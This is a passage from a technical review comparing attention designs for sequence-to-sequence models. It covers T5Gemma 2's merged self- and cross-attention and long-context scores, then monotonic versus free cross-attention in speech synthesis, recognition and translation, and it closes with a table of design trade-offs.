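In *T5Gemma 2*, Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) combined cross-attention with the decoder's self-attention. Both use the same query, key and value matrices, and one softmax covers the input tokens and the output so far. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), every decoder layer can attend to all final encoder states, but five out of six layers restrict self-attention to a sliding window. The model uses rotary encodings, but the T5Gemma 2 paper does not specify how the model numbers the encoder's positions relative to the decoder's.

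Merging the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention saved 6.5% of the parameters and lowered the average benchmark score from 47.8 to 47.5. Giving only every sixth layer access to the encoder lowered it to 46.5, so frequent access to the input seems to matter more than a separate cross-attention mechanism. The merged softmax may also change how people can interpret the weights, because the weights on the input no longer have to sum to 1. A head can attend to earlier output when nothing in the input is relevant, so it has less need to put weight on a full stop. But the input now has to share the weight with a growing output.

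Zhang and colleagues trained T5Gemma 2 on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens and tested it on up to 128,000. On RULER, a set of tests that mostly require finding information in a long text, the largest version scored 81.7 at 32,000 tokens and 57.6 at 128,000. Gemma 3, the decoder-only model from which it was built, scored 66.8 and 51.7. After further training on instructions, however, Gemma 3 scored higher at 128,000 tokens, with 46.9 against 39.5. T5Gemma 2 has a full-sized encoder in addition to its decoder, which makes it larger than Gemma 3. Both models' scores fall as the text gets longer, and more training data has evidently not prevented this.

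### Built-in order or free attention

Building order into the model can eliminate some errors entirely. Very Attentive Tacotron made no mistakes on repeated words and could read texts about nine times as long as its training recordings, and TADA produced no hallucinations as its paper defines them. Neither result depends on having similar texts in the training data.

Free attention has practical advantages. One architecture can serve many tasks, and preference training does not change the finished model's speed or structure. Wang and colleagues also object that hard constraints tend to make speech less natural, though soft constraints did not do so in the listening tests of Battenberg and colleagues. Ordinary text also causes few problems. CosyVoice2's error rate on it was already 1.9%, which left little room for a better alignment to help.

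More data does not reliably replace a built-in order. In Dang and colleagues' comparison, Higgs Audio v2, trained on ten million hours of speech, had a character error rate of 9.6% on one test set, while IndexTTS2, trained on 55,000 hours, had a rate of 0.3%. Clean data may matter more than the amount, although the two systems also differ in other ways. Settling the question would require training both kinds of model on the same data at large scale, which none of these studies did.

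For speech synthesis, the evidence favours a built-in order when texts are long or repetitive, and shows little difference otherwise. Speech recognition follows the same fixed order, but attention can also work there without having that order built in. The recogniser of Swietojanski and colleagues handled continuous recordings without any rule against moving backwards, once it had usable positions and the right training examples. Hard monotonic attention makes more errors, so it is useful mainly when the transcript has to appear while someone is still speaking.

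Free cross-attention works better for translation, and its advantage grows as the word order changes more. The small loss for Vietnamese suggests that forward-only attention is usable for languages with similar word order. When a language model answers questions or continues a text, there is no fixed order to build into its attention.

| Design | Assumption about the task | Failure it removes or reduces | Cost |
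|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-mixture and dynamic convolution attention | Output follows the input in order | Losing the place in long texts | No search by content; one in ten training runs failed on one dataset |
| Very Attentive Tacotron | Broadly in order, with relevant text nearby | Losing the place in long or repetitive texts | Training 12–20% slower; more difficult to configure |
| Hard monotonic attention | Never goes back; one position per step is enough | Having to wait for the whole input | 1.4 points more word errors in speech; 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU for Vietnamese |
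| Progress encodings (VoiceStar) | Fairly even pace and a known duration | Stopping at the wrong time; many errors beyond the training length | Duration set in advance; errors still grow with length |
| One speech vector per text token (TADA) | Each token has its own stretch of audio | Skipped and inserted text | Separate aligner; lower audio quality |
| Attention guidance | Some heads already align in order | About a quarter of errors on difficult texts | A second model to train |
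| Preference training with alignment loss | Some heads already align, and errors are easy to detect | Most severe content errors | 156,000 generated pairs; too much sharpening cancels the gain |
| Free cross-attention with rotary encodings | No fixed order | No specific alignment failure | Depends on training data; weaker on very long inputs |
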